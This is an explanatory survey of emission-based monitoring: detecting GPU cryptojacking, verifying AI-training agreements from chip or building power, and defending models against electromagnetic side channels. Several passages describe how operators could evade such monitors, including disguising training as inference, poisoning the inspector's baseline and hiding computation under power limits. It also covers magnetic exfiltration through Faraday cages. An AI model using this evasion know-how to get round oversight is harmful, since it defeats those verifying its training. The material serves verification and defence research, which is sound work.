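Cryptojacking means breaking into someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders often prefer graphics cards because the cards mine quickly. According to *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024), counters in the main processor can reveal mining on that processor with 96% accuracy but are not enough to detect it on a graphics card. An intruder with full control of the machine can also switch off any software that looks for mining.

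*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a separate detector with no network connection. A $3 magnetic sensor sits on the outside of the computer's case, and a Raspberry Pi analyses its readings. The prototype cost about $40. Four of the five researchers later developed ModelSpy.

Mining means calculating hashes, short numbers that a formula produces by scrambling data. The miner can't predict which data will give a suitable hash, so the card tries millions of inputs a second. In Ethash, a common mining algorithm, each attempt involves two calculations and 64 reads from random places in a large table.

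The card handles these attempts in batches. It gives each multiprocessor as many threads as its registers can hold, then assigns more as these finish. Xiao and colleagues found one peak in the magnetic signal per batch, so the frequency of the peaks is

f = H / N

Here H is the number of attempts per second and N is the number of threads in a batch. A GTX 1080 Ti has 28 multiprocessors, each with room for 800 threads if a thread needs 80 registers, so N is 22,400. At 33 million attempts per second, the calculated frequency is 1,473 Hz. The researchers measured a peak at about 1.5 kHz. When they removed either the calculations or the memory reads from Ethash, the peak disappeared.

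### How well the detector worked

Xiao and colleagues tested 12 NVIDIA cards and two AMD cards. They recorded about 19,000 one-second traces of mining and about 58,000 traces of 80 other tasks, including games, video encoding and neural network training. Thirty-six of these other tasks kept the card more than 99% busy, so the detector couldn't identify mining from a heavy load alone.

The detector identified 98.6% of the mining traces on average, and 92.1% on the worst card. The false alarm rate averaged 0.31% and was at most 0.69% on any card. But the researchers trained and tested the detector on traces from the same set of tasks, so unfamiliar programs might cause more false alarms. They also ran only ten of the 80 tasks on the AMD cards.

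The table shows how detection changed in other conditions. All the tests used a GTX 1080 Ti, except the last, which used 13 other cards.

| Condition | Mining traces detected |
|---|---|
| Five unfamiliar mining programs | 98.3% to 100% |
| Room with more than 30 servers | 97.4% |
| Sensor 24 cm from a metal case | more than 91.5% |
| Other work slows mining by less than 79% | more than 96.5% on average |
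| Other work slows mining by more than 79% | less than 50% |
| Miner pauses for up to 77% of the time | more than 81% |
| Two mining algorithms at once | 70.6% |
| Trained on the GTX 1080 Ti, tested on other cards | 83.3% on average, 49% at worst |

Mining was hardest to detect beside a demanding game, because the two programs take turns on the card and the game's signal hides the regular peaks. An intruder could also try to avoid detection by slowing the mining down. Xiao and colleagues consider this acceptable because slow mining earns little and costs the victim less. An intruder who controls thousands of machines might still find it worthwhile.

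Gangwal and Conti used magnetic signals to detect cryptocurrency mining on ordinary processors. Cao, Xu and colleagues later did the same for graphics cards, using a method that learns without labelled examples (*Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*).

### Learning what is normal

A detector that looks for mining will miss other kinds of unauthorised work. *EDDIE* (2017) describes a more general method for finding malware. During training, it records the emissions of a device's normal programs, especially the spikes that loops add to the spectrum. It raises an alarm when later emissions don't fit this record, for example because an intruder has inserted code. It can therefore detect previously unseen malware.

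Monitoring emissions needs no software on the device and doesn't slow it down, which suits small devices with little computing power to spare. These devices usually repeat a few tasks, so their normal behaviour is easy to record. On a desktop computer, legitimate changes such as a newly installed game would also look abnormal.

The US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on this kind of monitoring in 2015. In 2019 Sehatbakhsh and colleagues published EMMA, which uses emissions to verify the software and hardware of small devices.

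### A detector that watches 10,000 machines

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 machines, ten of which are secretly mining cryptocurrency. Its detector catches 99% of the miners and wrongly flags 1% of the other machines. It will find all or nearly all of the ten miners but also flag about 100 other machines, so only about one alarm in 11 will be correct.

This is the base-rate problem, which also arises when an eavesdropper looks for rare visits to listed websites. The share of alarms that are correct is

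share = d · m / (d · m + a · (n − m))

where n is the number of machines, m the number that are mining, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate.

| Machines mining | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each check lasts. In *MagTracer*, each check covers one second. If 10,000 busy machines each had a false-alarm rate of 0.31% per second, they would produce 31 false alarms every second on average.

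If the company investigates only machines that fail two independent checks, the expected number of false alarms in the example falls from 100 to one, and the detector still finds 98% of the miners. But the checks are often not independent. A machine that runs an unusual but legitimate program every day may fail every time, so the company also needs a record of such programs.

### Checking whether a data centre is training AI

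Researchers have proposed using similar sensors to enforce agreements on AI. If an agreement limits the training of powerful models, an inspector has to check that a data centre isn't training one while claiming only to run finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses sensors outside the chips, and the others include whistleblower programmes and devices that monitor network traffic.

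The simplest technical check uses a card's own measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They identified training with about 98% accuracy, but detected only 43% of it when it was disguised most effectively. The operator also controls the software that reports these measurements and could replay old ones. A sensor on the power cable avoids this weakness.

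Training differs from inference in two ways that affect the current. After each pass through the network, the card works backwards to calculate how every weight should change, then updates the weights. The update needs a lot of memory traffic but little arithmetic, so power dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found this dip especially useful for recognising training on their H200.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. The fourth alternated short LoRA updates with long stretches of inference, and the classifier detected only 48% to 88% of the training. A separate rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

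### Comparing the signal with declared work

Because an inspector can't anticipate every disguise, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests recording the signals of permitted work and flagging anything that differs, much as *EDDIE* does for small devices. Kimpson tested this approach on one H200. He built a detector using only recordings of the card's current while it was idle, processing prompts or generating tokens. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

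There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 cards would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one event is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The card was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour.

The method depends on the inspector's recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of these recordings, the detector flagged all prompt processing, which would alert the inspector to the mistake. A dishonest operator could cause a more serious failure by secretly training while the inspector makes the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The inspector therefore has to make sure that no training takes place during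 the recordings.

An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplications, kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. His tests used one small model on one card, and he did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

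### From one card to a whole data centre

Large training runs use thousands of cards that calculate together, exchange results and start again about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls at the same time. The power draw of inference varies more randomly because it follows users' requests, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a whole-building meter could detect this rhythm. With two readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute check, or about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's checks reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

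The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid 13% of runs for a whole day, but in small experiments on a real card, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result. An operator could also use batteries to smooth out the power draw, unless the inspector placed a meter between the batteries and the cards. Some legitimate inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm to training and cause false alarms. The researchers want to repeat the test on real training across many cards but don't yet have the equipment.

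### How much work a power meter can rule out

An inspector may also need to know how much computation took place. The same three researchers examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. Multiplying zeros, for example, flips few bits and so needs little power. An operator can run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on hidden work, without raising the total above what honest work could use. The number of hidden operations is at most

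hidden = ((r_high − r_low) · n + E) / r_hidden

Here n is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each might use, r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and E is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else. On an NVIDIA A100, r_high, r_low and r_hidden were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. Even if E is zero, each declared operation could therefore free enough energy for about two hidden ones.

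After also allowing for the time the hidden work needs on the card, the researchers calculate that the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the card's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the card runs 8-bit operations faster. No single program may be able to reach this worst case, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

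The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector reruns the declared work on trusted hardware and knows the card's clock speed. The calculation also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two language model workloads that the researchers measured. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work barely improves on the original limit.

### What else the sensor could reveal

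Rerunning the work requires access to the operator's model and data, which companies and governments want to keep secret. A precise sensor creates a similar problem, because an inspector with a detailed recording might learn much more than whether the operator is training a model. Maia and colleagues reconstructed the design of neural networks from 47,000 readings a second at a power cable, and the mining detector takes 38,400 a second with a sensor of the same price. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that reconstruct users' text from the way some language models divide work among their parts.

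One answer is to record at low resolution. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with a 256th of their original readings. But that still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, close to the rate Maia and colleagues used, so it may not protect a network's design. Two readings a second for a whole building would reveal far less, because they combine the power of many cards and are too slow to separate layers. Slow readings from a single card offer less protection, since *Energon* recognised known models from seven readings a second.

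Another answer is to control what information leaves the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public sensor design, and that the operator scan the sensors for hidden parts and keep them off the internet. Inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as they do at nuclear facilities. Confidential data could go to a separate cluster that the inspector runs in a room controlled by the operator. The room might need metal shielding because the cluster would give off signals too.

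Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design or identify the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Accurate monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre rather than its emissions. Their device would store only hashes of the data, which don't reveal the contents. An inspector could later ask the operator to submit selected data to a secure facility, which would check it against the hashes and the rules. The device would also have to remove messages hidden in the timing or electrical properties of the traffic, because the hashes wouldn't record them.

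## Shielding, noise and randomised computation as protection

An eavesdropper can learn a secret from a machine's emissions only if the signal stands out from the noise and varies with the secret. Shielding and distance weaken the signal, and added noise masks it. Software changes can make the signal vary with something other than the secret.

### How much shielding shortens the range

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB leaves a tenth of the signal's amplitude. In the far field, amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so an antenna has to come ten times closer to receive the same signal. Behind a shield of A decibels, the range becomes

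new range = old range · 10^(−A/20)

ModelSpy, which reconstructed neural networks from radio emissions, worked at up to about 6 metres. Shielding of 20 dB would cut that range to 0.6 metres.

The calculation assumes that the attacker's equipment and the noise stay the same and that nothing reflects the signal. It also assumes that the shield works equally well in every direction and that the antenna is always in the far field. The last assumption is doubtful. If a whole graphics card 30 cm long radiates at 5.5 GHz, the far field begins about 3.3 metres away, so 0.6 metres is only a rough estimate.

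An attacker can also cancel 20 dB of shielding by using an antenna that collects 100 times as much power or by averaging 100 recordings of the same calculation. An eavesdropper can't average a sentence that the machine processes only once, so the same shield protects text better than it protects weights.

Enclosures need openings for air and cables. A slot leaks strongly once its length approaches half a wavelength (2.7 cm at 5.5 GHz), and any unfiltered cable can carry the signal outside. These openings and cables may be why the all-metal computer case in Zhan and colleagues' experiments weakened the signal much more on some sides than on others. Mohammadi and colleagues note that shielding and filters barely slow the computation but take up space and are expensive.

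### Why magnetic fields can get through metal

When a radio wave hits a metal enclosure, its changing field drives currents in the metal that create an opposing field. The voltage driving these currents is proportional to how fast the field changes. A magnetic field alternating at 1 kHz induces only a five-millionth of the voltage that an equally strong field induces at 5 GHz, so the metal's resistance can keep the opposing current small.

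A slowly changing field also penetrates further. Its strength falls to 37% over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. For copper, δ is about 0.9 micrometres at 5 GHz, 2 millimetres at 1 kHz and 2 centimetres at 10 Hz. Foil that stops radio waves may therefore barely weaken a 1 kHz field. A closed box of thick copper does better, because current can circulate around the whole box, but it does not stop a constant field. Blocking slowly changing fields usually takes thick steel or special magnetic alloys, which draw the field into the walls.

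*Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) demonstrates malware that alternates between memory access and arithmetic on a graphics card. This makes the current in the card's power cable, about 30 amperes, rise and fall at chosen frequencies. A magnetic sensor up to 35 cm away received 133 bits a second, with an error rate below 1.2%. The method also worked with the computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block electromagnetic fields. The malware could also send data 14 metres through the card's gigahertz emissions, but shielding can block those. *ODINI* (2018) also describes sending data out of a Faraday cage by magnetic field.

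In both cases, software inside the cage transmits on purpose, which makes the signal much easier to receive than accidental leakage. The experiments show that the field escapes the cage, but not that an eavesdropper outside could reconstruct a neural network.

Magnetic fields have a short range, but shielding shortens it by a smaller factor than it weakens the field. According to Maia and colleagues, the field around a power cable falls with the square of the distance. A shield that weakens the field tenfold (20 dB) would therefore cut a range of 35 cm only to about 11 cm.

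### Distance and the TEMPEST rules

Keeping eavesdroppers at a distance weakens the signal they receive, as a shield does. The signal is 20 dB weaker at 100 metres than at 10. Governments use both methods in TEMPEST, their rules for protecting classified information from leaking through emissions. The Council of the EU's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019) describe one approach that divides buildings into zones and tests the equipment, and another that operates it in a shielded enclosure.

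Germany's information security agency, the BSI, publishes its version of the zones. The table, from the BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, shows how far the controlled area must extend around each class of equipment. Level A devices have the weakest emissions and Zone 3 devices the strongest.

| Class of equipment | Distance needed for SECRET information | Distance needed for CONFIDENTIAL information |
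|---|---|---|
| Level A | over 8 m | over 8 m |
| Zone 1 | over 20 m | over 8 m |
| Zone 2 | over 100 m | over 20 m |
| Zone 3 | over 1,000 m | over 100 m |

BSI decides case by case when the controlled area around a device extends less than 8 metres. According to its *Division of buildings and properties into zones*, it sorts buildings into matching zones, and a bunker or shielded enclosure can count as Zone 3, the outermost, if it weakens the signal as much as 1,000 metres of open space would. In the far field, a signal is 34 dB weaker at 1,000 metres than at 20 metres, so a well-shielded room in a city centre can replace a very large controlled area.

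The main US standard is NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* defines three levels of equipment, from Level I, which contains classified signals best, to Level III. NATO's equivalent, SDIP-27, also has three levels. Level A is the strictest, according to the trade website Test & Measurement Tips. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) requires commercial products in NATO systems to meet its emission rules.

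US authorities don't require these measures everywhere. A defence checklist, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), lists them for consideration at all sites outside the continental United States but only at selected sites within it. The decision also depends on the information's classification level. For less protected equipment, NSA's *Zoned Equipment*, an archived page from 2009, advises users to choose a building zone that reduces the radiation to an acceptable level at the nearest controlled boundary.

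Outsiders can't easily check whether the emissions in the published experiments would break these rules. The BSI keeps some details of its tests classified and discloses them only to manufacturers that show a legitimate interest and meet its security requirements.

### Noise, jamming and decoy work

Raising the noise amplitude tenfold hinders an eavesdropper about as much as adding 20 dB of shielding, but it takes 100 times the power. The eavesdropper can also average out noise that differs between recordings.

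A jammer transmits the noise by radio, as the nearby Wi-Fi access point did by accident in the ModelSpy tests. A jammer in ModelSpy's band of 5 to 6 GHz would also disturb the office's Wi-Fi, and many countries prohibit deliberate jamming. If the jammer is some distance from the computer, an attacker with a directional antenna can partly avoid the noise.

Noise from the chip itself is harder to separate from the signal because both come from the same place. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a design that uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches on and off continuously. The oscillator increases the chip's power consumption while it runs.

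Decoy work adds a misleading signal instead of a random one. A computer might run a decoy neural network alongside the real one, but a small decoy may not be enough. The cryptocurrency mining detector MagTracer usually kept working until other programs used most of the graphics card's capacity.

A language model can also generate dummy tokens after its real answer to hide the answer's length. If every answer takes 300 passes, an observer who counts them learns nothing about its length. But an answer of 40 tokens needs 7.5 times as much work. At 20 milliseconds per pass, the user has the answer after 0.8 seconds, while the card stays busy for 6 seconds. Padding answers to the next multiple of 50 would add much less work but would still reveal the approximate length.

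Another approach is to keep the chip's activity constant. Balanced logic does this by switching the same number of bits in every operation, whatever the data, but it makes the chip larger and slower. Disabling dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) is a poor substitute, since it gave attackers a more informative signal on NVIDIA cards.

### Shuffling the order of operations

Many attacks compare the same moment across thousands of traces. Batina and colleagues suggested changing the order of the multiplications within a layer each time the network runs, so that a given moment no longer corresponds to the same operation in every trace.

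If a layer performs 200 similar operations in random order, the operation the attacker wants appears at any given moment in only one trace out of 200. The correlation therefore falls to a 200th of its unprotected value, and the attack needs about 40,000 (200²) times as many traces. A better attack adds up the signal at all 200 moments, which always include the right one. The total contains about 14 (√200) times as much noise, so this attack needs about 200 times as many traces as one on an unprotected network.

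The processor can't shuffle the layers, because each layer needs the previous one's output, so their types and sizes stay visible. Shuffling may also fail against attacks that don't depend on individual operations. The spectrogram in the Raspberry Pi attack averages over hundreds of rows of the output layer's matrix at a time, so changing the order of the rows might make little difference. Shuffling the 2,048 multiplications within each row seems more promising, but fetching weights out of order would be less efficient.

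### Splitting a secret in two

Masking makes the numbers inside the processor unpredictable. To protect the hidden state h of a language model, the software chooses a random vector r and multiplies the output layer's matrix W by h − r and r separately:

W · h = W · (h − r) + W · r

Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let h be (4, 1) and r be (7, 3). Then h − r is (−3, −2).

| Calculation | First result | Second result |
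|---|---|---|
| W · h without masking | 9 | 7 |
| W · (h − r) | −8 | −9 |
| W · r | 17 | 16 |
| Sum of the two parts | 9 | 7 |

In the next run, r might be (1, 5). The two parts are then (2, −9) and (7, 16), which also add up to (9, 7). The processor works with different numbers each time, so an attacker can't predict which bits will flip, even after guessing h correctly. Masking protects secret weights in the same way, because the attacker may know the network's input but doesn't know the random number that the software subtracts from it.

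Splitting the secret into two parts roughly doubles the computation because the processor performs two matrix multiplications instead of one. The output layer of Llama 3.2 1B then needs about 526 million individual multiplications per token instead of 263 million. The running time may increase less if the processor fetches each weight once and uses it for both parts. An attacker who combines the signals from both parts can still recover the secret but needs more traces. Splitting the secret into three parts makes the attack harder still but roughly triples the original computation.

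Masking is harder for nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, the first result is 9, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. But applying ReLU separately to the two parts, −8 and 17, gives 0 and 17, which add to 17. Adding the parts before applying ReLU would give the right answer but expose the secret. The same problem arises when a language model chooses a token, because the software has to compare the scores. If it adds the two parts first, the unmasked scores appear in the processor, and anyone who knows W can work back from them to h.

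*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes a working solution for a simple network on a programmable chip, Dubey and colleagues' MaskedNet. Its activation function only determines whether a sum is positive or negative. A special circuit finds the sign by working through the two parts bit by bit without adding them openly. The sign still depends on the input, so the designers also made that step's power consumption as constant as possible. Each run took twice as long, and the design needed 2.7 times as many logic units.

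An attack on the masked network's power consumption still failed after 100,000 traces. The benefit of masking is hard to quantify because Méndez Real and Salvador give two figures for the unprotected network. They report that an attack succeeded with 200 traces, but also that identifying a weight with 99.99% confidence took 45,000. The test of the masked network used only about twice as many traces as the second figure.

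The guarantee also depends on the kind of numbers the processor uses. Suppose a program uses only the digits 0 to 9 and wraps around, so that 2 − 5 gives 7. If r is a random digit, h − r is equally likely to be any digit whatever h is, so seeing h − r reveals nothing about h. Real processors wrap around in the same way when they use whole numbers, but over a larger range.

Floating-point numbers, which most neural networks use, don't wrap around. If r lies between −10 and 10 and the attacker learns that h − r is 12, h must be at least 2. A wider range for r reveals less but causes rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers around 1,000 are 4 apart. If h is 0.01 and r is 1,000, h − r rounds to −1,000, and adding r back gives zero instead of 0.01. Masking is therefore better suited to networks that store their weights and intermediate results as whole numbers.

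Masking doesn't change the order or length of the layers, or the number of passes, so an observer can still work out the architecture and count the tokens.

### Disguising the layers

Luo and colleagues developed a way to hide a network's architecture. Their system, NNReArch, changes how a compiler (the software that turns a network into instructions for the chip) divides each layer into smaller blocks. The result of the calculation stays the same, but the emission changes. On the accelerator they tested, a convolution produced a repeating pattern whose duration was

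duration = M · (N · w + S)

where M is the number of repetitions, N the number of bursts of activity in each, w the length of a burst and S the pause before the next repetition. Different block sizes change these values, so an attacker has to work out the block sizes as well as the layer's dimensions.

Compilers normally choose the fastest division and reuse it for every layer of the same size, so an attacker who has identified one such layer can easily recognise the others. In its balanced mode, NNReArch gives layers of the same size different divisions that are almost as fast. For VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutions, this increased the number of combinations an attacker might have to check from 62,559 to 169,712 and made the convolutions take 3.06% longer.

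The balanced mode makes an attack only slightly harder. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can identify one layer at a time and use a computer to compare a trace with 169,712 candidates quickly.

The secure mode also makes some layers imitate others. For example, a convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on images 14 pixels wide needs as many multiplications as one with 128 of each on images 28 pixels wide. Luo and colleagues made the two layers' emissions look alike by adding a pause of about 0.35 milliseconds to each repetition of the 256-channel convolution. Disguising eight of VGG-19's 16 convolutions slowed them by 15.42%. Eight is a good choice because it leaves the attacker with 12,870 possible selections of disguised layers, more than any other number would.

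An attacker who accepts a disguised layer as genuine will also misjudge the next one, since each layer's input depends on the previous layer's output. Luo and colleagues expect this to make attacks much harder, but they don't measure how often an attacker would still succeed. The hardest test would be a ModelSpy-style attacker, who could train a neural network on thousands of disguised examples. Luo and colleagues experimented on one accelerator, and graphics cards may offer different ways to divide a layer.

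### Choosing protection for a particular place

Distance can't protect a small computer in a public place, because an attacker may be able to hold a probe against it. A metal cover over both sides of the circuit board, inside a case that detects opening, would at least force the attacker to tamper with the device. Masking and shuffling can protect the data if the processor has time to spare. Masking only the output layer of a model like Llama 3.2 1B would add about a fifth to the running time, because that layer contains about a fifth of the weights, but it would leave the earlier layers exposed.

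For an office workstation, the likely eavesdropper is in the next room. The simplest protections are to use a closed metal case and keep the workstation away from shared walls, which also protects web browsing and other programs. The concrete wall in Zhan and colleagues' tests weakened the signal by 4.3 to 8.6 dB. A case that provides 20 dB would have to be better sealed than an ordinary metal one. Together with the wall, it would reduce a range of 6 metres to between 20 and 40 centimetres, under the same assumptions as before.

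In a data centre, a shielded room with filtered power lines and guarded surroundings protects thousands of processors without slowing them, whereas masking would roughly double the arithmetic on each. The room doesn't help against a sensor already inside it, so the operator also has to inspect new equipment and control who enters.

### What security guidance asks of AI companies

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND writes that many people think a model's weights are too large to steal in full directly through a side channel. It warns that an attacker could instead steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. A key is a much easier target because it is short and stays the same each time the machine uses it.

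RAND also introduced a scale of five security levels. The highest, security level 5 (SL5), should plausibly withstand the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their preliminary draft sets out what an AI company would need to build in advance:

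- *Rooms:* TEMPEST protection for every area where staff or machines can reach the protected models, with radio shielding in the construction. The draft prohibits windows unless safety rules require them, and these must have shielding too.
- *Power:* dedicated equipment that prevents anyone from reading the machines' activity from the power line.
- *Racks:* additional shielded enclosures for the systems that process the most sensitive models.
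- *Connections:* cables only, with no wireless devices.

These requirements go further than the US defence checklist, which calls for TEMPEST measures at only some sites within the country. They would address both the gigahertz signals that ModelSpy received and the slower changes in power that reveal training. Shielding designed for radio may do little against slow magnetic fields, so the draft's rules on who can enter and what they can bring in also matter. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided which TEMPEST zone the protected areas should belong to. They put emission protection in their first draft because companies need years to plan it.

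According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emissions except for classified work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that it is hard for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret.

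The US standards agency NIST has begun work on guidance for AI data centres. In July it published a draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), and invited comments until 25 September. The agenda for a related workshop (NIST, 2026) listed talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3.
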